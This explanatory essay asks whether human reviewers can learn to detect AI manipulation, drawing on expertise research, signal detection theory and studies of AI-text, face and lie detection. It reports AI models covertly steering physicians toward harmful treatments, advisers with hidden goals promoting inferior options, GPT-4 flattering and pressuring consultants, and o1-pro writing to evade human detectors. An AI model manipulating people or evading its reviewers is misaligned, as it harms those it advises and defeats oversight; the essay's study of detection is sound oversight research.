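# Can human reviewers learn to notice when an AI system is manipulating them?

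## What the question means and when expert intuition can be trusted

Companies that build AI systems, and the hospitals, banks and government offices that use them, rely on people to check the systems' output. A reviewer (or overseer) may grade a model's answers one at a time, read records of its conversations with other people, or be the professional who makes the final decision on whether to act on its advice. Manipulation is hard to check for because an output may be shaping the reviewer's judgement while the reviewer is assessing it. Some experienced professionals quickly notice trouble in their own fields without being able to say how. Whether reviewers could learn to notice manipulation in the same way depends partly on how AI systems behave and partly on how human expertise forms, which psychologists have studied for far longer than AI behaviour.

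A recent trial suggests that even experts can find it hard to notice when an AI model is manipulating them. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, gave 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care anonymised cases from that field and an AI model to consult as they made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions without knowing it. The first set told the model to steer the physician towards the correct option, and the second told it to steer towards a harmful one. At the decision points where the model was steering, physicians made the harmful choice 2% of the time under the first set and 49% under the second, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least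 one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Two physicians reported suspecting that the AI was steering them.

Nobody had warned these physicians about steering or asked them to look for it. Most people who use an AI adviser are in the same position, but a dedicated reviewer would not be. The trial is therefore good evidence about what medical experts notice unprompted, but not about what they might learn to notice. Expertise in brain injuries is also different from expertise in manipulation.

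### What counts as manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and they divide it by method. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Google DeepMind used this definition in experiments with about 10,000 people. In the resulting paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny, while manipulation gets around that scrutiny.

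Deception is narrower: it is the special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Plenty of manipulation does without it. Playing on a person's emotions to get them to do something, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, need not leave any false belief behind. A reviewer who looks up every factual claim will therefore catch a good deal of deception and may miss the rest. (Coercion falls outside the definition because it forcibly restricts what a person can choose, and so does nudging, which rearranges how the options appear.)

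Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does harm as a process, because it disregards the person's capacity to deliberate. It leads to a harmful outcome only if it works and the change goes against the person's interests. Failed attempts therefore still count as manipulation, as do successful ones that turn out well. Bad outcomes can also come from honest mistakes. Surgeons and firefighters learn from outcomes, but outcomes are only loosely related to the manipulation that a reviewer is supposed to detect.

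Definitions of manipulation also differ on whether it requires intent. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Pakistan in which an AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis for a woman whose blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, and supported the suggestion with a muscle test that the physicians had never received. The researchers had planted that error, but an ordinary model that invents a test result can produce the same sentence without any aim. El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output by how it is likely to affect people and don't mention intention, so the sentence might well qualify. It would not qualify under Akbulut and colleagues' wording, which refers to "deliberately circumventing" a person's reasoning. Both definitions involve influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often to serve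 a goal hidden from that person.

Even the core leaves hard cases. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, report a 2026 trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what caused what) analysed data with an AI coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. On the four analytical decisions, the practitioners chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points when asked to justify their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

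It is unclear whether the agent manipulated the practitioners. Each of its arguments looks like rational persuasion on its own, but the practitioners did not know that the agent had been assigned a side to favour, and Akbulut and colleagues include transparent goals in their definition of rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while also shaming the client's body. If so, two careful reviewers will sometimes label the same conversation differently, and someone who practises on disputed labels will learn, at best, how one labeller judges them.

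### Talking with the system and reading about it afterwards

The physicians and analysts were all talking with the system they were supposed to check. Other reviewers never talk with the system and only read transcripts of its conversations with someone else. The two jobs have different requirements, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

A reviewer who questions an AI system in conversation also gives it a chance to manipulate them. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a conversation lets a system adjust its approach to what the person has just written, and that a long one allows influence in steps too small to notice. Questioning the system can even make matters worse. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to choose one of a fictitious company's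 clothing brands for investment. When the consultants probed a recommendation, the model first piled up statistics in its favour. When they pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them it was being transparent, but kept the same conclusion. It then used a widening mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody had given it a hidden goal, so reviewers today may not see the same sequence, but each question they ask still gives the system another chance to persuade them.

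A reviewer reading transcripts can stop, reread, and compare one conversation with many others. It should also help that the AI's words were aimed at someone else, but this may help less than one would hope. A one-sided argument that persuaded the user can persuade the reviewer too, and the reviewer often doesn't know what the user already knew or wanted. These points are inferences from how reading a transcript differs from taking part in the conversation. The physicians' trial tested only people taking part in the conversation.

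### Intuition as recognition

A reviewer with hundreds of outputs to check cannot reason slowly about each sentence, so it matters a great deal whether the feeling that something is off can be trusted. The standard account of when to trust such intuitions is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition works. They had expected to disagree, but report that they agreed most of the time.

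Both accept Herbert Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, recount an experiment that shows how specific this skill is. Masters and novices glanced at a board and then tried to recall it. Masters did much better when the position came from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

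On this account, a hunch about manipulation can be trusted only if it comes from recognizing something, and Kahneman and Klein derive two conditions from that.

Expert intuition can be trusted only when two conditions are both met. First, the environment must supply valid cues, meaning features with a stable relation to what turns out to be true. Such an environment is called high-validity. The expert need not be able to name the cues, just as a small child can tell dogs from cats without being able to explain how. Second, the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

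Their best example of both comes from neonatal intensive care. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers then used structured interviews about specific incidents to infer what the nurses had been responding to, instead of relying on the nurses' own theories. The interviews revealed a range of cues and patterns, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. Certain signs meant the reverse of what they would mean in an adult, so a nurse trained only on adults might have misread them. After confirming the findings with nurses at a second hospital, researchers turned them into a course for newcomers to the ward.

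This is the model to copy for training reviewers, which means finding the people who are already good, working out what they respond to, and teaching it. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but that doesn't show that its graduates caught more infections. An explicit list of cues also seems to suit beginners better than experts. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of skin diseases in which junior doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they read a list of the visible features before looking at the photograph, while family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list than without it.

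Stock picking fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, the price would already have risen, so traders have no stable pattern to learn from experience. Manipulation might fail for a similar reason, since manipulators would want to avoid signs that everybody knows about. But a situation can meet the condition even when it includes an opponent. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity situation because good players get better at identifying favourable bets, even though the other players are trying to mislead them, and they count warfare as one too.

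Practice can also teach the wrong thing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments in which experience produces false intuitions "wicked", and took an example from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a doctor often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he suspected. When they developed typhoid, he got quick and frequent feedback that seemed to confirm his hunches.

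Something similar could happen to a reviewer, though the parallel with the typhoid story is an inference. A reviewer who suspects an AI system of manipulation might ask it a leading question about whether it was being manipulative. Many systems are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The system might then apologise and admit to manipulation, and the reviewer would count this as another correct detection.

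A more common problem is missing feedback. A blood test showed whether the nurse's hunch was right, but a reviewer who approves a manipulative answer may never hear about it again, and the people it manipulated can't be relied on to report it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people consulted an AI adviser about purchases or personal troubles, and some of the advisers had a hidden objective of promoting an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, for the purchases and other financial choices, the steering shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 79% and 87% of participants called the steering advisers helpful afterwards. A reviewer who learned from user ratings would therefore learn to approve most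 of these manipulative answers.

The amount of practice reviewers would need is uncertain. Larrick and Feiler cite the familiar figure of about 10,000 hours for the highest levels of expertise, but also chess players who reached grandmaster in 3,000. A child needs far less practice to recognise a dog. Larrick and Feiler stress that hours spent on easy cases stop helping after a while. This is a concern for reviewers because most of the outputs they see are not manipulative, and the manipulations that come to light are the clumsier ones.

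### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein are firm that reviewers cannot trust a hunch just because they feel sure of it. Skilled and mistaken intuitions both come to mind unbidden as a single answer, and people have no internal signal to tell them apart. Calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, is often poor. According to Larrick and Feiler, predictions that people make with 90% confidence typically come true about 70% of the time.

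Kahneman had encountered the problem as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could foresee how they would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. He called this the illusion of validity.

This is partly because people's confidence tends to depend on how consistent the information is, and only weakly on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can leave people very sure of themselves. If this is also true of reviewers, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't be, then a fluent output whose paragraphs all support each other will feel sound whether or not it is.

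A reviewer who is also the target of manipulation faces a further difficulty. Experts can be very good at noticing when something breaks a familiar pattern, and Kahneman and Klein treat this as a mark of real expertise. But they find that people are much worse at working out where their own judgements came from. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand pulls people's estimates towards it, and the people affected confidently deny that it influenced them. Research on expertise therefore gives some support, under the right conditions, for trusting a reviewer's sense that a text looks wrong, but very little for trusting a reviewer's sense of being manipulated.

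Skill in one part of a job also doesn't guarantee skill in another. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether the evidence showed expertise in them. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the norm. It feeds overconfidence because professionals who are consistently right about one kind of question get no warning when they move on to another.

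Auditing is the example closest to detecting manipulation. Kahneman and Klein remark that auditors with expertise in "hard" data such as accounts receivable may do much worse with "soft" data such as indications of fraud. The remark rests on a personal communication from Shanteau, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what else is known. A reviewer might be excellent at finding bugs in AI-written code, or false citations in an AI-written brief, and have no skill at noticing that the brief is manipulative. Colleagues who see the reviewer's excellent record on bugs would find that hard to believe.

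### How to score a reviewer

If confidence and reputation are both unreliable, reviewers' accuracy has to be measured. This requires both the hit rate, which is the share of manipulative outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-manipulative outputs that the reviewer flags. The hit rate is nearly useless on its own because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%.

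In a hypothetical example, one reviewer, Ruth, flags 60% of manipulative outputs and 20% of innocent ones, while another, Omar, flags 80% and 60%. Omar catches more manipulation, but Ruth is better at telling it apart from innocent outputs, because her two rates differ by 40 percentage points and his by only 20.

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics made for this sort of comparison, treats each output as leaving the reviewer with some impression of suspiciousness. Manipulative outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves that partly cover each other. The reviewer picks a threshold and flags whatever falls above it. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime":

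d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Ruth's d' is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.09. Omar's is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59, and a reviewer who flagged at random would score zero.

Omar has a stronger response bias toward flagging, meaning he is generally more ready to flag. Response bias is usually measured by c, which is minus one half of the sum of the two z values. Zero is neutral, a positive value means reluctance to flag, and a negative value means eagerness.

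| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Response bias (c) | +0.29 | −0.55 |
| Flags raised per 1,000 outputs, if 50 are manipulative | 220 | 610 |
| Share of those flags that are correct | 14% | 7% |

The last two rows depend on the base rate, the share of reviewed outputs that are manipulative. At 5%, most of even Ruth's flags are false alarms, and at lower base rates the share of false alarms rises for both reviewers.

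An organisation that most wants to avoid misses would do better to ask Ruth to lower her threshold than to hire Omar. With the same d' of 1.10, she could catch 80% of the manipulative outputs, as Omar does, while flagging 40% of the innocent ones to his 60%. An instruction is enough to change a reviewer's threshold, but sensitivity has to be learned, if it can be learned at all. A training course that made Ruth perform like Omar would look successful to anyone who counted only the hits, even though it had made her worse at telling manipulative outputs from innocent ones.

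The physicians' trial shows why both rates matter. Only two physicians voiced suspicion of steering, but we can't infer a hit rate close to zero because nobody had asked the physicians to flag anything. Some may have noticed the steering and not thought it worth mentioning. To measure detection properly, a study would have to tell physicians that flagging was part of the task and count how often they flagged the honest version too.

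Few authors have directly addressed whether reviewers can learn to notice manipulation by AI, so the answers have to draw partly on research about related problems such as lies, AI-written text and phishing (fraudulent messages that pose as genuine ones). One answer is that they can, because manipulative outputs carry regular signs, and people who practise on enough labelled examples and are corrected promptly can learn to recognise them, much as the nurses recognised infection. Another is that they cannot, because the signs are too faint or changeable and reviewers too rarely find out whether they were right, so experience will make them more suspicious and confident but no better at telling manipulative outputs from honest ones. The third is that they can do so only with aids, since a hunch may start an inquiry but structured questioning and tools are needed to complete it.

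## The case that reviewers can learn it

Reviewers may be able to learn to notice manipulation because AI systems repeat themselves. A con artist works in a personal style on a limited number of victims, but a single AI model answers millions of people from the same training and keeps reusing the same phrases and lines of argument. If its ways of manipulating people recur too, a reviewer who reads thousands of outputs will see them often enough to learn to recognize them, perhaps without being able to name the signs.

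Researchers can also make labelled examples whenever they need them. In the physicians' trial, they got a model to steer its users simply by telling it to, so they knew which instructions had produced each answer. A trainer could produce thousands of such answers, mix them with honest ones, and immediately tell the trainee which were which, giving more reliable feedback than people get in most professions.

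So far this is only an argument. Its best support is that some people have become very good at a related task, telling AI-written text from human text.

### Readers who could tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. The researchers had a model write a counterpart to each of these articles from the same title and subtitle, at roughly the same length, so that the freelancers couldn't use the topic to tell which was which. The freelancers read the articles in random order, without titles. For each one they chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced their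 decision and explained it in a paragraph. The researchers didn't tell them which articles they had labeled incorrectly.

The articles came in five batches of 60, and AI wrote half of each batch. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the AI articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, released while the experiments were under way, wrote those in the fourth and fifth. For the fifth, it was also given detailed instructions for passing as human, which the researchers call "humanization".

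Four of the freelancers rarely used AI models or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first batch they flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, for a d' of about 0.13, which is barely better than guessing. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Five others, who regularly used AI models for writing and editing, flagged about 93% of the AI articles and only 3 to 4% of the human ones, for a d' above 3. Their average confidence was only slightly higher, at 4.39.

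Only these five "experts" went on to the other batches. Their majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. Of the automatic detectors the researchers tried, only the commercial program Pangram did about as well.

| Batch | Experts' average hit rate | Experts' average false-alarm rate | Annotator 3's hit rate | Majority-vote errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 87% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% | 0 |
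| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 93% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 17% | 1 |
| o1-pro, humanized | 74% | 7% | 0% | 0 |

The written explanations give some idea of what the experts were responding to. Vocabulary came up in 53% of them, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the quality of the quotations in 22%. The experts knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the non-experts suspected any fancy word. Non-experts also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although the professional journalists made more grammatical mistakes than the models. Many of their false alarms came from attributing neutral prose to AI.

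Some of the experts' cues were subtler than a word list. They noticed when everyone quoted in an article talked the same way, and that journalists repeat "says" while models use "notes" and "explains". One expert reported responding "Hello, AI" to a GPT-4o conclusion full of phrases like "beacon of hope", which is close to what Simon meant by recognition.

The experts may also have known more than they could write down. Before the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid each of them to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to o1-pro with instructions to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. Four of the five experts still caught between 87% and 100% of those articles. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same guidebook and asked it to detect the articles, it caught 3%. Perhaps the guidebook left out part of the skill, as the neonatal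 nurses' own theories had. But o1-pro may also have followed its instructions imperfectly, and the experts found at least one new sign in the humanized articles, the overuse of titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." before people's names.

### Annotator 3

The averages don't show how sharply one person's accuracy fell. Annotator 3 was a copyeditor and proofreader with a master's degree who used ChatGPT every day. This annotator got 54 of the 60 articles right in the first batch, the minimum to count as an expert, then 60 and 58 in the next two. The score fell to 35 on the o1-pro articles and 29 on the humanized ones, slightly below the 30 expected from guessing. By then, Annotator 3 was marking nearly every article as human-written.

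The explanations show that Annotator 3 mistook o1-pro's informality for a sign of a human writer. o1-pro used contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" much more freely. Annotator 3 had not mentioned formality in any explanation for the second and third batches, but cited it in two thirds of the explanations for o1-pro and 83% of those for humanized o1-pro.

Nothing in the experiment would have alerted Annotator 3 to this. Nobody gave feedback, and the false-alarm rate stayed between 0% and 3% over the last four batches, so anyone who checked only the accusations would have thought the annotator was careful and fair. If something similar happened to a reviewer of AI conduct, the first visible sign would be fewer flags, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the AI system.

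The group did much better than its weakest member because the experts relied on different cues. Only Annotator 1 noticed that the models kept using the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Annotator 4 looked at how an article flowed and whether its details had a purpose, and Annotator 5 looked at whether the quotations sounded like speech. When Annotator 3 was wrong, the other four could still outvote the mistake. They could not have done so if all five had learned the same cues from the same teacher.

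### How they came to be good at it

Russell and colleagues stress that they did not train the experts, which seems to conflict with the view that expertise requires prolonged practice with feedback. The experts may already have had that practice at work. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft and then edits it knows who wrote each sentence, and someone who also edits human writers sees plenty of human writing. That amounts to months of labelled examples, even though nobody intended it as training. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), which presents an AI-text detector that explains its verdicts, similarly describes such people's background as "possibly informal" training.

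The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Two small pieces of evidence support it. One non-expert used AI models daily, but for finance and operations work rather than writing, and did poorly at the task. Annotator 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT, and their false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 30% on the Claude batch. However, three other annotators who had also never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles.

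Selection also explains part of the result. After one frequent user stood out in an initial round, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people who edited AI text, used AI models often and had a background in editing or writing. They tested the ten on five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those went on to get at least 90% of the first batch right. So six of ten people with relevant experience failed either the test or the 90% threshold, and the high scores on the first batch come partly from excluding anyone with low ones. The other four batches are the fair test, and on those the five experts (the four recruits and the original frequent user) still did very well, averaging a hit rate of about 86% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%, even with Annotator 3 included. Some frequent users are therefore excellent detectors, but an organisation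 that hired people for their hours with ChatGPT would find that many of them are not.

### Learning from feedback in one sitting

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, compared people who got feedback with people who did not, which Russell and colleagues' experiment did not do. They took extracts from a varied collection of Czech writing and had GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. They then showed people about 100 words of the AI continuation beside about 100 words of the real one and asked which a human had written. Each of the 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, judged 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three included only to check attention. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to learn after every pair whether they had been right, while the rest learned only their score at the end.

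Participants who got immediate feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each further pair, while the other group showed no trend. Every pair contained exactly one AI text, so participants could not raise their scores by becoming more suspicious in general, and the gain must come from telling the texts apart. Sensitivity (d') was about 0.55 with feedback and about 0.19 without. The feedback group reached half the sensitivity of the hypothetical reviewer Ruth after a single short session with no teacher.

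Nobody told the participants what to look for, and part of what they learned was to stop trusting bad cues. People found the AI text more readable in about 70% of the pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. They expected AI text to be static and formal, like an administrative document. Participants without feedback acted on these beliefs throughout. A few of them, but nobody in the feedback group, ended up wrong so consistently that they must have been following a rule that was the reverse of the correct one.

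The results on confidence matter at least as much for reviewers. Both groups were about equally confident on average. In the group without feedback, accuracy was lowest when people were most certain. At the very top of the confidence scale it fell below 50%, so reversing those judgements would have made them more accurate. In the group with feedback, high confidence went with high accuracy. Just seventeen corrected answers were enough to remove one of the dangers that Kahneman and Klein warn about, at least for the rest of that session.

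The Czech results conflict with Russell and colleagues' account on one point, because how often participants used AI models made no difference to how well they did in either group. The two findings can be reconciled if people learn from closely editing text whose origin they know. Milička and colleagues asked only about frequency of use, and most uses of an AI model don't involve scrutinising its prose. The passages were also much shorter than a news article and in a different language. But this explanation was devised after the fact, and the simpler reading, that exposure alone teaches little and correction teaches more, may well be enough.

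Earlier attempts at training had achieved less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of accusations of AI authorship in Amazon reviews, cites work on the older model GPT-3 in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Milička and colleagues point out that this training was brief instruction given beforehand, and that only one of its three versions, the one built on examples, had a significant effect.

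### Training on faces

Experiments with AI-generated photographs of faces show a similar pattern, and the best of them produced larger gains. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that AI faces look too average. They tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned, more attractive and less distinctive than real ones. People perceive these qualities accurately but draw the wrong conclusion, because they suspect that odd-looking faces are AI-generated when such faces are more often real.

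*People can learn to spot AI faces*, an account for general readers by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, describes the training, in which participants rated around 100 faces on six qualities, such as symmetry and memorability. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated, but participants had to work out from the examples how the qualities differed. In the test, participants saw new faces and had to pick the one AI face out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Their accuracy rose from 40% to 80% after about an hour of training. All 45 improved, and several came close to a perfect score. As in the Czech experiment, their confidence became a reasonable guide to their accuracy only after training. A Canadian laboratory then obtained equally strong results.

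All the faces came from one image generator, StyleGAN3, and Dawel and colleagues do not yet know how long the benefit lasts. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a different short programme that was still working 20 days later.

Teaching people a list of faults to look for has worked less well. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a lesson of about five minutes that pointed out rendering errors, such as a misplaced tooth or a strange hairline, and included practice with feedback on a few faces. Untrained members of the public had a d' of −0.49, meaning that they judged AI faces to be real more often than real faces. A trained group scored −0.07, which is about the level of guessing. People with exceptional face recognition scored 0.02 without training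 and 0.74 with it, which suggests that aptitude matters as well as training.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, also taught people to inspect a face region by region for flaws. Afterwards, participants correctly identified 79% of synthetic faces, up from 57%, but recognised only 63% of real faces as real, down from 78%. Their ability to tell the two apart (d') rose slightly, from about 0.94 to 1.15, while their response bias (c) shifted from +0.30, a reluctance to call faces fake, to −0.24, an eagerness to do so. The course mostly made participants more willing to call a face fake, a problem familiar from training in lie detection.

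The two studies don't clearly show that labelled examples work and checklists don't, because Dawel and colleagues trained people for much longer than Gray and colleagues did and tested them differently.

### A thousand people who could not tell

Other recent studies have found that people can't detect AI text at all. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 participants, who moved a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". The average rating for each of the six AI models was close to the midpoint, and ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly. The paper concludes that people can't tell the difference, and recommends cryptographic records of where content came from instead of reliance on readers.

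The study is weaker evidence about human and AI text than its size suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so perhaps 50 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since they work out at about two judgements per person but the paper gives a minimum of five. The newest of the six models was GPT-4o, which Russell and colleagues' experts detected most easily.

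Still, the result is probably right for the general public. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review from 2026, reports similar results for many professionals. The review includes 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, and a handful of athletes and experienced coaches who often could not tell an AI-written half-marathon plan from a coach's. None of this contradicts the optimistic view, because chance-level scores from untrained readers are weak evidence about whether people can learn the task. Loth and colleagues describe no training or feedback, and untrained people did badly in the other experiments too. Russell and colleagues' non-experts were close to chance on the same articles that the experts labelled almost perfectly, so the information was in the text, but the non-experts did not know how to use it.

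Loth and colleagues found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but declined after about 30, and participants increasingly called everything fake. Russell and colleagues' experts, who had a week for each batch of 60 and could take breaks whenever they liked, showed no comparable decline. If fatigue explains the difference, a trained full-time reviewer with a long queue could lose much of the benefit of training early in the working day.

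### Where the comparison breaks down

The main objection is that manipulation, unlike authorship, depends on the goal behind a text and on who reads it. Who wrote an article is a fixed fact, and the researchers in these experiments knew it with certainty. But take the sentence "Most people in your position choose the longer contract." If it is true and the customer has asked what others do, it is useful information. If the system picked it from a dozen relevant facts because its operator earns more from long contracts and this customer has shown a fear of standing out, it may well be manipulation. The words are identical in both cases, so reviewers could not learn to tell them apart by practising on the words alone.

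The cues that made Russell and colleagues' experts so good at recognizing AI writing would not help here either. The model uses the word "testament", three-part lists and the name Emily whether or not it is trying to manipulate anyone. A reviewer of AI outputs already knows that an AI wrote them. The reviewer needs some difference between a model's manipulative outputs and the same model's honest ones, and the experiments on authorship don't show that any such difference exists. Skill does not seem to transfer even between much more similar tasks. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports, as its title indicates, that spotting synthetic faces and spotting synthetic voices are separate abilities.

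The readers also had an easier task than a reviewer has. In most of these experiments, half the items were AI-made, whereas manipulation may be rare. The articles were also not written to change the mind of the person judging them, and even the humanized ones were meant only to pass as human.

Someone who thinks reviewers can learn this could reply that a hidden goal can have an effect only if it changes the system's outputs somewhere. A system with the goal of selling long contracts must mention some facts and omit others, and a bias might become visible over a whole conversation, or fifty conversations with different customers. A reviewer who knows what the customer asked for and whose interests the operator serves would also have more evidence than the text alone. This reply is reasonable, but it is a conjecture about manipulative outputs, and it partly shifts the task from recognising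 a text at a glance to judging it in context.

The evidence from authorship therefore carries over only for how people learn. People can learn to make distinctions that most of the public can't, they can learn them from labelled examples without being told the cues, and correction can bring their confidence into line with their accuracy. These are facts about human perception and memory, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't hold when the labels are "manipulative" and "honest". But training would produce skill only if the labels corresponded to something a reader can perceive. Where careful people disagree about the label, as they may with the coding agent that argued honestly for whichever side a coin toss had assigned it, feedback would teach the trainee to agree with the trainer.

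The design of the authorship experiments could also be used to test whether people can detect manipulation. Russell and colleagues paired each human article with an AI article on the same subject so that only authorship differed. A manipulation experiment could pair two answers from the same model to the same person's question, one written with a hidden goal and one without. The physicians' trial already used instructions that could generate such pairs. If trained readers could tell the two answers apart at better than chance, on questions and goals they had not seen in training, optimists would have direct evidence and would no longer need to argue by analogy with authorship detection.

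## The case that they cannot

People have been trying to catch liars for far longer than they have been trying to spot AI-written text. Every adult has heard many lies and had good reason to notice them, yet people mostly lack a reliable sense of when they are being lied to. Pessimists about reviewers take this as evidence that long experience is not enough. They add that everyday life hides the mistakes people would need to learn from, and that people who talk with AI systems already miss much of the influence on them.

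### Lie detection after a lifetime of practice

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 41 people each judged 16 strangers, who spoke for just under a minute each, and half of the statements were lies. The paper excluded experiments that trained the judges or gave them aids such as a polygraph, so its results describe ordinary, unassisted judgement.

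The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. If calling a lie a lie counts as a hit, and calling a truth a lie counts as a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is 39% and the sensitivity is:

d' = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

Bond and DePaulo calculated d' separately for each group of judges and got a slightly higher average, 0.24. Both figures are less than a quarter of the d' for Ruth, the hypothetical reviewer.

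The paper also reports a "d" of about 0.40, which is twice as high because it is a different index. It takes the difference between how truthful the truths and the lies seemed, and divides it by how much judges differ from one another. A judge's score is usually an average over many statements, and averages vary less than single impressions, so the same small difference gives a larger number. The higher number is good evidence that the ability exists, but it doesn't mean that any single judgement is more reliable.

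Accuracy barely changed with the circumstances. Fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%. Groups that caught more lies also tended to accuse more truth-tellers, so experiments differed largely in how readily people accused. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker, which suggests that reviewers of text lose little accuracy by not seeing or hearing a speaker. Judges who talked with the speaker were about as accurate as onlookers, but more inclined to believe what they heard. If that carries over to AI, reviewers who read transcripts would be less trusting than people who talk with the system, but no better at telling manipulation from honesty.

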